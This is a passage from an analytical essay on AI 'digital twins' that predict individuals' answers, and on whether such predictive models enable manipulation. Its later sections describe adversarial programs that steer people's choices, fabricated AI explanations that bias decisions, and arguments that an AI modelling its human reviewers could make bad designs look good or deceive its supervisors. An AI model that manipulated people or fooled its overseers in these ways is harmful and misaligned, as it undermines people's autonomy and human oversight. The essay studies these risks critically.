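| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

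The smaller model had an advantage because it was trained on hundreds of other people's answers to the same questions. But when the researchers trained it with demographic facts alone, it reached only 62.2%, so most of its success depended on other information about the individual.

Some of the predictions were easy because the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Talking to Ruth for another two hours might therefore add little, unless the interviewer asked about something new.

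### Why the ratios flatter

The 2024 version of this study became known for its 85% result, which was the simulations' accuracy divided by how consistently participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. The same calculation now gives 92% (72.8 ÷ 79.5). Someone who knew nothing about any participant and always gave the most common answer would score 75% (59.3 ÷ 79.5).

A more informative measure is how much a method closes the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and people's own consistency. That gap is 20.2 percentage points. Claude closes 13.5 points of it, or about two thirds, with the interview and survey answers, but only 1.1 points with demographic facts. The smaller trained model closes almost four fifths of the gap.

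When Claude predicted people's scores on five personality traits from demographic facts, its average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as if it had given everyone the average score. Its predictions still had a correlation of 0.73 with the actual scores. The correlation measures whether Claude got the pattern of a person's five traits right, and it is probably high because many people have similar patterns. Adding the interview and survey answers raised the correlation to 0.86 and cut the average error to 0.47. People's own scores two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.30 on average.

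### Choices about money

Knowing more about people did not improve predictions of their choices in the economic games. In these games, players decide how much money to share with another person, whether to trust a partner, or whether to contribute to a common fund. With choices scaled from 0 to 1, Claude's average error was 0.27 using demographic facts and 0.29 using the interview and survey answers. Predicting that each person would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28.

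The participants' own choices two weeks later differed by only 0.21, so they weren't choosing at random. But the simulations kept making choices closer to those that would earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how this affects their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. Ruth's decision about Bristol involves a salary as well as her opinions, so the games may be a better guide to it than the survey.

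Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, and a fourth owns shares in it. They collected the data and did the first analyses before the company existed, but revised the study afterwards. They have shared their code and offer other academics the survey answers but not the interviews, so nobody else can fully repeat the work.

### Nineteen new studies

A team based at Columbia University got a much less encouraging result using people from *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset that Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built by asking 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions each. The questions covered personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to risk and money, and reactions to classic psychology experiments. Twins made from the answers had done well on questions held back from the same dataset, with an accuracy of 71.7%, or 87.7% of people's own consistency.

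For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025, published in *Science Advances* in 2026), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited these people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The researchers gave partial credit for near misses. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one of six possible steps, so its accuracy is 0.833. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers.

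| What the AI model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Fourteen demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All their answers to the 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The difference between 0.746 and 0.748 is small enough to be chance. The correlation still improved, which is possible because a twin can rank people better without getting closer to their actual answers. Suppose Ruth rates her wish to move at 2 out of 7 and her colleague Sam rates his at 4. Twins given only demographics might answer 3 for both, so each is wrong by 1. Better-informed twins might answer 3 for Ruth and 5 for Sam, which are also wrong by 1, but a recruiter can now tell that Sam is the more promising candidate. A correlation of 0.197 is still weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and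 intelligence.

They found five systematic ways in which the twins differed from people:

- The twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed by 0.252 on average from the answers of the people they represented, but by only 0.175 from those of an AI model that knew nothing about anyone.
- They relied on stereotypes. Their answers were closer still, at 0.132, to those of twins that knew only a person's demographics.
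- They were more accurate for some groups, including people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views.
- They had a slant of their own. They were more trusting of other people than their human counterparts were, and more accepting of employers who use algorithms to hire staff.
- They were too rational and knew too much. On questions with a correct answer they tended to show perfect knowledge, which the people didn't have.

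### Why the two studies disagree

Peng and colleagues used different AI models, mainly GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025 and is much older than Claude Opus 5.5. They also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but no combination of model and settings raised the correlation above 0.232. They then trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 people's answers to each new question. It had the same information about each person as the twins, but its correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that the 500 answers contained little that could predict the new ones.

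It also matters whether a correlation is calculated across questions or across people. Peng and colleagues note that the 2024 version of Park's study reported much higher correlations, but calculated them across questions for each person. Suppose that almost everyone answers about 7 when asked whether family matters, 4 when asked whether strangers can be trusted and 1 when asked whether they enjoy queuing. A model that predicts 7, 4 and 1 for everybody will correlate almost perfectly with Ruth's answers across the three questions, but it can't tell her apart from anyone else. A correlation across people on any one question would reveal this.

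The researchers' choice of questions probably explains more than either of these. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a general survey from an interview about similar subjects and other answers to the same survey. Peng and colleagues tried to predict reactions to unfamiliar material from personality tests and reasoning problems.

A German study supports this explanation. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) made twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which surveys the same households every year. They tested the twins on 183 questions from the same survey, using freely available AI models and the same two measures as Peng and colleagues. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation was 0.590, three times the figure in the Columbia study. The survey covers subjects such as jobs, family and household equipment, where one answer often makes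 another easy to guess (a retired man, for example, is unlikely to spend time commuting).

Park and colleagues also checked whether their simulations were too alike. Simulations given only demographic facts agreed with the real person 61% of the time and with a generic simulation, based on no particular person, 75% of the time. Simulations given the person's interview and survey answers agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64%. So simulations can capture something particular to a person, at least when the questions are close to what the person has already talked about.

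### Right on average, wrong about individuals

Digital twins can reproduce the overall result of an experiment without predicting how individual participants answered. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, examined 12 experiments in the Twin-2K-500 data. One tested framing, in which different groups see the same choice described in different words. The wording changed people's answers by 0.76 of a standard deviation and the twins' answers by 0.94, so the twins got the overall effect roughly right. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003, which means that a random twin from the same group would have predicted a person's answer about as well as their own twin did.

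The median correlation over the 12 experiments was 0.028, and the highest was 0.260. Wang and colleagues then used newer AI models to predict how hostile American Democrats and Republicans think the other party is, a subject on which personal information should help more. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.222.

Twins don't always get the averages right either. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) tested twins that used Claude Opus 4.6 to answer three of Pew's national polls. Their results differed from the human results by 12 percentage points on average, and by 16 points for Republicans. Individual errors therefore don't simply cancel out in a large sample, as random errors would.

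Researchers at MIT and elsewhere tested whether AI models can predict how a person will respond when circumstances change, according to Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026). They interviewed 54 people about subjects such as public surveillance and building more housing, then asked the models to predict each person's current opinions and their answers in new hypothetical situations. The best model correctly predicted 77.6% of current opinions, but only 68.6% of answers in new situations. People gave the same answers two weeks later 85.7% of the time.

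Longer interviews didn't reliably help with the new situations, and they lowered one model's accuracy from 61.8% to 59.0%. On questions about healthcare, when GPT-4o, an older model, predicted that a person's attitude would change, it was right about the direction 89% of the time, but it was right only 49% of the time about whether the attitude would change at all. From a twin like this, the Bristol firm could learn that opening its books would make Ruth keener on the job, but not whether it would be enough to make her accept.

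A twin's accuracy also depends on what it has to predict. Russian researchers interviewed 645 people and had five AI models predict 38 measures of their personalities, values and attitudes. CNews' *Ученые СПбГУ выяснили, какие психологические особенности человека способен воспроизводить ИИ* (2026) reports that the models did better on religiousness and extraversion, which show fairly directly in how people talk about themselves. They did worse on hidden anxiety, attitudes to pleasure and ideas about fairness. They also made people seem kinder, more honest and less narcissistic than the tests did. A twin of Ruth might therefore be too ready to explain her refusal by love for her father.

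Most people have never given a two-hour interview, so a modeller might have to rely on their online posts. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues gave AI models people's Facebook posts and asked the models to complete a personality questionnaire as those people would. The answers were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them. The models did best with people who were near the middle of each trait, whom a modeller could predict fairly well by assuming they were average. These were older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and newer ones may infer more from the same posts.

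Human judges aren't very good at predicting individuals either. In Du, Guo and colleagues' *TwinVoice* (2025), judges saw a record of a person's past writing and had to pick which of four replies that person had written. On a sample of these questions, the majority vote of human judges was right 66% of the time and GPT-5 was right 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Training a model on people's choices

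Another approach is to train an AI model on how people behave in general, then let it adapt to one person. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained the language model Llama 3.1 on 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicts a person's next choice in an experiment. Its predictions were more accurate than the original Llama model's for people who were not in its training data, and it also worked on some new kinds of task.

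How well Centaur predicts people depends on the task. In the "two-step" task, a person makes one choice that usually leads to a particular second choice, which may then earn a reward. Some people plan ahead, while others repeat whatever was rewarded last time. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur scored 0.51 on this task. The score is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability Centaur gave to the choice the person actually made. Giving each of two options a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69, and predicting every choice correctly with certainty would score 0. A score of 0.51 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.6, so Centaur does better than chance but often gives a low probability to the choice the person makes.

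Centaur's critics mostly object to calling it a model of human thought. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for producing that behaviour, and that it would probably fit any sufficiently regular data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* makes a similar point about the two-step task, where Centaur reproduces the mixture of planners and repeaters found among people but has no explicit mechanism for planning.

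These are objections to treating Centaur as causally complete. Someone who only wanted forecasts could ignore them as long as the forecasts were good, but would have less reason to trust Centaur in situations unlike the experiments it learned from. Peng and colleagues found that their twins did worse when built on Centaur than on GPT-4.1. They suggest that the older Llama model underlying Centaur or the unfamiliar format of the questions may be the reason.

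Kinzinger and Hartmann describe a follow-up by Binz and colleagues, which found that the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant makes it behave less like people. This may be one reason twins are too rational. The follow-up also found that asking an ordinary chatbot to adopt someone's persona did not improve its predictions of that person's choices in these experiments.

### Whether people's own consistency is a ceiling

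The limit on how well a model can predict a person's answers could be higher or lower than test-retest agreement, depending on why people change their answers. Researchers often treat this agreement, which was 79.5% in Park's study, as the limit because it seems unreasonable to expect a model to predict someone's answers better than that person can.

Suppose Ruth answers yes to a certain question with a probability of 0.8 each time, regardless of her earlier answers. Her answers on two occasions will agree with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. But a forecaster who always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. His accuracy is higher than her test-retest agreement because his prediction is fixed, while both of her answers vary by chance.

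For questions with two possible answers, people agreeing with their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time is compatible with very different limits on how well they can be predicted. If people gave their more likely answer to every question with a probability of 0.88, they would agree with themselves about 79.5% of the time, and the best possible forecaster would be right 88% of the time. If they had a settled answer to 59% of the questions and tossed a coin for the rest, they would agree with themselves just as often, but no forecaster could do better than 79.5%. Asking everyone a third and fourth time would help show which description is closer to the truth.

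Real changes of mind also make the limit on prediction higher than the agreement between the two surveys. If Ruth loses confidence in the government between the surveys, her answers will differ, though a good model could have predicted the first. Memory can make the limit lower than the agreement. If she picks an answer at random and repeats it two weeks later because she remembers it, her answers will match even though nobody could have predicted her original choice.

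Two weeks is also a short time between tests. For 131 of their questions, Park and colleagues compared their participants' consistency with estimates from surveys that asked the same people again after two years. Their participants were more consistent on 108 of the questions. The highest accuracy a model could reach is therefore lower for predicting what Ruth will think in several years than for predicting what she thinks now.

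Some of the inconsistency may come from people having no settled answer to some questions, like the price the student put on his bets. A predictively complete model could still give the right probability for each answer, but counting correct guesses doesn't show whether a model missed Ruth's answer because she was undecided or because it was wrong about her.

Chance variation doesn't explain all of the simulations' errors. For survey questions with ordered answers, such as "never", "sometimes" and "often", the correlation between Claude's answers and people's was 0.64. Park and colleagues used a standard formula to estimate the correlation without chance variation in either set of answers, and got 0.74. That estimate would be 1 if chance variation were the only source of error.

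Small errors also add up when a forecast depends on several opinions. Suppose a forecaster must be right about five of Ruth's attitudes to predict her decision, and is right about each with a probability of 0.728. If the errors are independent, he will get all five right only about 20% of the time. In practice the errors are probably related, and some attitudes will matter more than others, but a high score on single questions doesn't guarantee a good forecast of a decision that depends on several attitudes.

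### Predicting how lives turn out

An older experiment, the Fragile Families Challenge, tested whether large amounts of data could predict events in people's lives. Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who published the results in 2020, used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child. They gave 160 teams of researchers thousands of facts about each family, collected by the time the child was nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

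The organisers scored predictions on a scale where 0 means no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 means perfect. The best scores were only about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model that used four pieces of information about each family scored almost as well.

The teams used the machine learning methods of the late 2010s, so their results don't show what current AI models could do with the same records. But better software can't recover information that the records don't contain. In 2024, Ian Lundberg and colleagues reported on interviews with 40 of the families and concluded that many life outcomes should be hard to predict even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

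Even a predictively complete model of Ruth couldn't predict the course of her life, because it wouldn't show which situations she will meet. It could correctly predict that she would move to Bristol if her sister came home, and that she would stay if her father went blind, but still be unable to predict where she will be living in five years.

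## The argument from prediction to manipulation

A model that can't show which situations Ruth will meet could still be dangerous in the hands of someone who can arrange some of them. Suppose a recruiter for the Bristol firm owns a predictively complete model of Ruth, and the firm pays him only if she accepts the job. He could reason as follows:

1. The model gives Ruth's response to any situation she could be in.
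2. The recruiter can search those situations for one in which she accepts the job.
3. There is at least one such situation.
4. The recruiter can bring it about.
5. Therefore, the recruiter can get Ruth to accept the job.

This argument has a gap, because the recruiter may not be able to create the situations that would work. Ruth would move if her sister came back to live near their father, but the recruiter can't make her sister do that. He needs a situation that makes Ruth accept, that he can create, and that his search will find. If chance plays a part in her decision, he can only choose the situation in which she is most likely to accept.

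Even if he succeeds, he may not have manipulated her. Doubling the salary might work, and few people would call that manipulation.

### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits weaknesses in it, but its exact definition is disputed. A useful test of a definition is whether it covers someone who gives Ruth a true and decisive reason. Suppose the recruiter learns from the model that only one true statement would change her mind, namely that the firm lets its pharmacists work from home four days a week. He tells her this, she checks it, and she accepts.

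In their 2019 work on online manipulation, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. The recruiter doesn't seem to be manipulating Ruth in this sense, because she can see the reason for herself and wanting to stay near her father isn't a weakness. But she doesn't know that he used a model of her to choose that reason, so part of his influence is hidden.

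In a 1996 paper, Robert Noggle argued that people manipulate someone when they try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions differ from what they think these should be. The influence doesn't have to be hidden. A hospital manager who openly tries to make Ruth feel guiltier about leaving than he thinks she should is manipulating her. The recruiter isn't manipulating her if he thinks home working is a good reason to accept. But if he doesn't mention that the firm plans to end home working in March, he is manipulating her with a true statement.

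In 2023, Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed criteria for manipulation by AI systems, which may not have intentions in the ordinary sense. The criteria are whether a system has an incentive to change someone's behaviour, whether it acts as if it were pursuing that change, and whether the person is unaware of the influence. The researchers also discuss harm. An AI recruiter trained to maximise acceptances could meet the first two criteria even when it gave Ruth a true and decisive reason. Whether it manipulated her would then depend on how much she knew about what it was doing.

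Article 5 of the EU AI Act is narrower. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Telling Ruth about home working makes her better informed, so the ban doesn't apply. It probably also wouldn't apply to a lie that led her to a job she loved, if nobody was harmed.

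Armstrong and Mindermann give a mathematical definition in an appendix to their paper on inferring values. An AI "overrides" a person's values if it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour leaves her much worse off, by those values, than she could have been. Suppose the job with home working is worth 7 to Ruth and her present job is worth 4. Telling her about home working leads her to take the better job, so it doesn't override her values. A lie that made her refuse the job would leave her 3 worse off, but so would saying nothing, if she then refused because she didn't know about home working.

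Armstrong and Mindermann accept that, by their definition, an AI that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding her values. The definition is also too lenient in some cases. If an AI operated on Ruth's brain by force and she always chose what was best for her afterwards, the operation wouldn't count as overriding her values. They acknowledge that their formal model doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

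So on most of these definitions, the argument leads to manipulation only if the situation that gets Ruth to accept exploits a weakness or misleads her. A search for whatever makes her accept won't avoid such situations unless the recruiter excludes them. He may have no need to lie if the firm allows home working, but if it doesn't, a lie may be the most effective option the search finds.

### Finding something that works

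No existing model can predict Ruth's response to every situation, and searching an imperfect model makes its errors matter more. Suppose the recruiter considers 100 messages, each with a 0.3 chance of making Ruth accept, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will typically be about 0.55. The recruiter will choose the message with that estimate, which is the one the model overrated most, and expect it to work more often than not, but its real chance of working is still 0.3.

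Even with a perfect model, he couldn't test every possible message, because a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ twenty-word sequences. But he doesn't need the best one. He could start with an ordinary message, use the model to test small changes, and keep those that make Ruth more likely to accept.

He might also learn from a perfect model that some of Ruth's convictions are so firm that no message he could send would change them. Armstrong and Mindermann claim in a footnote that there are no theoretical limits to how successfully an AI could manipulate people's actions. They don't argue for this. The methods they have in mind include drugs and coercive brain surgery, and the claim is more plausible for surgery than for emails.

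But a firm conviction protects Ruth less than it seems to, because the recruiter may not need to change it. She might be determined never to live far from her father and still accept the job because she falsely believed that he had decided to move to Bristol. Her devotion to him would then be her reason for going. To protect herself from this, she would have to check what the recruiter told her.

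Ruth can check what the recruiter tells her by telephoning her father. The recruiter controls what he writes to her, but not what her father, her sister or the hospital manager tells her. The manager may also have a model of her. A complete model would predict the telephone call, so the recruiter would know not to tell that lie, which leaves him with fewer options. If Ruth is contrary, he also has to keep her from learning of his forecasts.

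### Errors over a whole conversation

A plan with many steps seems to require a much more accurate model. Suppose the recruiter writes ten messages in advance, and his model predicts each of Ruth's replies with 90% accuracy. If the errors are independent, it will predict all ten replies correctly only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With 75% accuracy, this falls to about 6%.

The recruiter can avoid most of this problem by reading each reply before he writes his next message. He then has to predict only one reply at a time, and a wrong prediction may waste only one message. If he needs only seven of the ten messages to have the effect he predicted, and each prediction has a 90% chance of being right, he will succeed about 99% of the time.

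This assumes he can recover from his mistakes. If one mistake in five makes Ruth stop replying, each message has a 2% chance of ending the conversation, and about 18% of conversations will end within ten messages. His mistakes may not be independent either. If he has misunderstood why Ruth wants to stay in Leeds, he may keep making the same mistake, although her replies give him a chance to notice it.

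### An adversary trained on models of people

Experiments on steering people with a model grew partly out of work on image recognition, where small changes to a picture can make software misidentify it. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that pictures altered to fool software also biased people who had little time to look. When they had to choose between two wrong answers, they tended to choose the one the alteration was designed to produce. The bias was significant only when people answered quickly.

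Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, applied a similar idea to choices. They took records of hundreds of people playing a simple game, and trained a small artificial neural network to predict each player's next move. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the network's moves in simulated games, because training it on real people would have taken too long. Finally, they tested the adversary on new players. They did this for three games:

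| Game | What the adversary controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares, either of which might give a reward | Which squares would pay in each round | People chose the adversary's target square 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they had no preference |
| Pressing a key when one shape appears, but not when another does | The order of the shapes | People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
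| Investing with a partner over ten rounds | How much the partner repaid | The adversary earned significantly more than a partner who repaid random amounts |

The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't give its target more rewards than the other square. Instead, it tended to assign the target's rewards to rounds when the player was likely to choose the target, and the other square's rewards to rounds when the player was likely to miss them. Some players tended to return to the target after choosing the other square and getting no reward. The adversary would then assign a reward to the square they had just left.

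In the key-pressing game, people saw 350 shapes and had to press the key for 90% of them. The adversary put more of the other 10% towards the end, when players made more mistakes. It still spread them out, probably because players would have become more alert if many had appeared together.

In the investment game, the player received 20 units of money each round and could send some to the partner. The experimenters tripled whatever the player sent, and the partner decided how much to return. The adversary, as partner, repaid generously at first, then much less, and nothing in the last round. Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method for a very different goal when they trained another adversary to make the two players' earnings as equal as possible, and it narrowed the gap.

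These were models of people in general, not of individuals. Each game had its own network, trained on data from 484 people in an earlier study for the squares, 770 people for the key-pressing and 232 for the investments. In the key-pressing game, the adversary received no information about the person's responses. In the other two, it adjusted to the player's choices but had no other information about the player. So someone may be able to influence Ruth without a detailed model of her, if he has a good model of people in general and can see how she responds.

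The adversary's success depended on the accuracy of that general model. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against a standard learning algorithm, without using data from people. The network that imitated human players chose the target square 58.1% of the time against this adversary, compared with 76.4% against the one trained on human data.

With real people, the second figure fell from 76.4% to 70%. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest this may be because they trained and tested the adversary on different groups of people. They also warn that an adversary can push a game into unusual situations, where the network predicts poorly because it was trained on few examples of them. The recruiter has the same problem when he picks the message that his model overrates.

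The adversary also had far more control than a recruiter would. It set every reward, shape order or repayment, within fixed limits. Players had little reason to care which square they chose, and each reward was worth one cent. They still chose the square the adversary was steering them away from 30% of the time. Dezfouli, who worked at the Australian research agency CSIRO, called the research "theoretical" but its implications "potentially quite staggering" (CSIRO, 2021). The experiments don't show whether the method would work on a decision like Ruth's, which she cares about and can discuss with other people.

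### Altered explanations and vulnerable players

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) tested a more realistic kind of influence. People judged 15 cases. In one task, they predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. For each case, they saw an AI's recommendation and an explanation of how much each fact about the defendant had counted for or against it. The other three tasks were estimating people's incomes, identifying biased text and identifying toxic text.

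Li and Yin trained one model for each task on the decisions of 42 to 80 people. The models predicted people's decisions with 65% to 79% accuracy. Li and Yin then used them to invent explanations meant to push people towards particular answers, such as that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants wouldn't. They started with random explanations and adjusted them step by step until the model predicted the answer they wanted. They left the AI's recommendations unchanged and designed the explanations to support them.

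In three of the four tasks, people who saw these explanations made significantly more unfair decisions than people who saw standard explanations, on at least one of two measures. The evidence was weaker in the fourth task, which involved toxic text. Influencing a group's average this way requires much less accuracy than controlling one person. A method that raised the acceptance rate from 30% to 35% would give a recruiter with 1,000 candidates about 50 more acceptances, but it would make little difference to Ruth.

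People rated the invented explanations about as transparent and useful as the standard ones, and Li and Yin infer from this that people generally failed to notice anything wrong. But each person saw only one kind of explanation and had nothing to compare it with, so similar ratings don't show that nobody was suspicious.

The same method could also help people. When Li and Yin invented explanations to push people towards answers that were more likely to be correct, their accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks. This case is hard to classify under the definitions. People made better decisions, so Armstrong and Mindermann's definition might not count this as overriding their values, and the EU ban requires significant harm. But the explanations misled people about why the AI had made its recommendations, which Noggle could regard as manipulation.

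*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) examines which people are easiest to influence. It uses very small neural networks to analyse how adversaries affect people in the two-option and key-pressing games. In the two-option game, the adversary changed how people tended to respond after receiving no reward, but did not significantly change how they responded to rewards. The paper classifies 36% of people as resistant.

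They also report that people's prior tendencies predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. This could help an adversary choose targets or a regulator decide whom to protect. But if susceptibility means the change from a person's starting point, some of the correlation may arise automatically. For example, if two people start with scores of 0 and 1 and an adversary moves both to 2, the one who started at 0 counts as more susceptible, even though both end with the same score.

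George and colleagues propose checking for manipulation by fitting a small model to each user's behaviour and looking for unusual changes. An online service could also cause such changes by accident, so an auditor would still have to find out what caused them. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar et al., 2026) studies a related threat, attacks by an AI on small teams of people and AI systems.

### Whether to build AI that doesn't model people

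One way to prevent an AI from using a model of people against them is to build the AI without such a model. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant argue that this approach deserves more work, though they don't claim their arguments are decisive. They are writing about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most kinds of intellectual work.

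Their main argument is about checking an AI's work. Suppose an AI designs a transport system for a new city, and human experts decide whether to build it. If the AI knows what experts find convincing, it may produce a design that looks good to them but isn't.

For example, suppose half of an AI's designs are good, and experts approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. An approved design then has about an 82% chance of being good (0.45 ÷ 0.55). If the AI uses a model of the experts to make its bad designs equally convincing, they will approve 90% of those too. An approved design will then have only a 50% chance of being good, the same as before the experts reviewed it.

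Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. They accept that the problem can arise even if the AI doesn't model people, because engineers who keep rejecting and repairing an AI until its designs look right may end up with one whose mistakes they can't see. But Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than when the AI itself searches for designs that people will approve.

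Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that mistakes in building an AI would be more dangerous if the AI understood people. An AI that knows what people want could do the opposite if a programming error reversed its goal. OpenAI described a minor case in 2019, when a bug made a language model learn to produce the kind of text that people had been told to rate lowest. Kumar and Garrabrant add that an AI with a good psychological model could more easily find ways to deceive the people supervising it. In their words, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space."

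Armstrong and Mindermann describe a danger that doesn't require a programming error. Suppose an AI is trying to serve Ruth's values, and the best life it can give her is worth 0.5 by those values. It could instead change her so that she also wants something very easy to provide, which would make her life worth 1 by her new values and 0.498 by her old ones. If the AI assigns even a 1% probability to the new values being the right ones to use after the change, the expected value of changing her is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.498, or about 0.503. This is slightly more than 0.5, so the AI changes her.

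There are strong arguments for letting AI model people. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is hard to tell an AI what people want if it can't model them, because written instructions usually leave out things people care about. Even a request for a transport system contains information about the people who will use it, so trying to remove every model of people might leave the AI with hidden ones that are harder to inspect. It might also make the AI much less useful, which would give an advantage to developers who let their AI model people.

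The claim that modelling is close to manipulation is also too general. A model that predicts which crimes a police force's detectives can solve wouldn't be close to being able to plan a perfect crime. To manipulate people, an AI would also need a goal that manipulation served and a way to influence them.

Kumar and Garrabrant thought that AI trained on human writing and video was more likely to develop models of people than AI trained in artificial environments. Today's leading language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so building AI without any model of people would require a very different approach. Keeping Ruth's personal records from an AI would be easier, but the AI could still combine a general model of people with what it learned from her replies. In the game with two squares, Dezfouli's adversary needed only a general model and the player's choices.

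## Whether knowing more about a person makes persuasion stronger

The Bristol recruiter could simply write to Ruth and adapt to her replies, as Dezfouli's adversary did. Before paying for a detailed profile of her, he would want to know how much more persuasive it would make him. Researchers have tested this by giving some persuaders information about the people they address and withholding it from others. Personalising a message means changing it to suit what the persuader knows about the person.

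### Personal data against facts and evidence

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each person rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100. Most then had a text conversation with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for the position, and rated their agreement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these people and a control group that had no such conversation.

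They tried three ways of personalising the conversations:

- They gave the AI the person's first rating and the person's own explanation of it.
- They trained the AI further on earlier conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine other facts, such as the person's age, education and party.
- They used a second program, called a reward model, to predict how persuasive each of 12 or 20 draft replies would be and send the best one. For some people, the reward model also received all the personal information.

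On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Other changes made more difference:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the recipient | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A reward model choosing replies for freely available AI models | 2.32 |
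| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message from it | 3.60 |

These figures come from different comparisons, so they can't be added together. The reward model helped commercial AI models much less, by about 0.63 points. But personalisation had by far the smallest effect. An AI told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points, about 19 times as much as personal information added.

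Some strategies that depend on understanding the other person, such as appealing to their moral values or asking about their views at length before arguing with them, did worse than that plain instruction. The instruction to use facts worked best, although the resulting claims were often wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

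In the experiments behind the 0.43-point average, the AI without personal data still learned about people as they talked. Someone who opposes a new railway because of its cost will probably say so in the first few messages. The experiments therefore measured what a profile adds to a conversation, which may be less than it would add to a letter. The average is also compatible with large effects on a few people. If personal information moved one person in a hundred by 43 points and did nothing to the rest, the average gain would be 0.43 points.

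### Winning by quantity

AI can out-persuade experts without a profile of the person it is talking to. A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested AI models against several groups of human persuaders. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and earned bonuses for doing well. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

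The paper's main text says the AI was instructed to provide information, and mentions no personal data about the people it talked to. Its advantage seems to come from writing faster and at greater length. The AI replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received eight hours of extra coaching. These limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

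Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations, which their data can't distinguish. Each claim may persuade people a little more. People may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Or a persuader who makes more claims may be more likely to include the one that matters to the listener.

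If the last explanation is right, quantity can partly replace knowledge of the person. Suppose one in twenty of the things the recruiter could say about the job would change Ruth's mind, and he doesn't know which. If he picks 12 claims at random, he has about a 46% chance of including at least one that works (1 − 0.95¹²). With 37 claims, the chance is about 85%. A complete model would let him succeed with a single claim, but this advantage would matter much less if Ruth was willing to read all 37.

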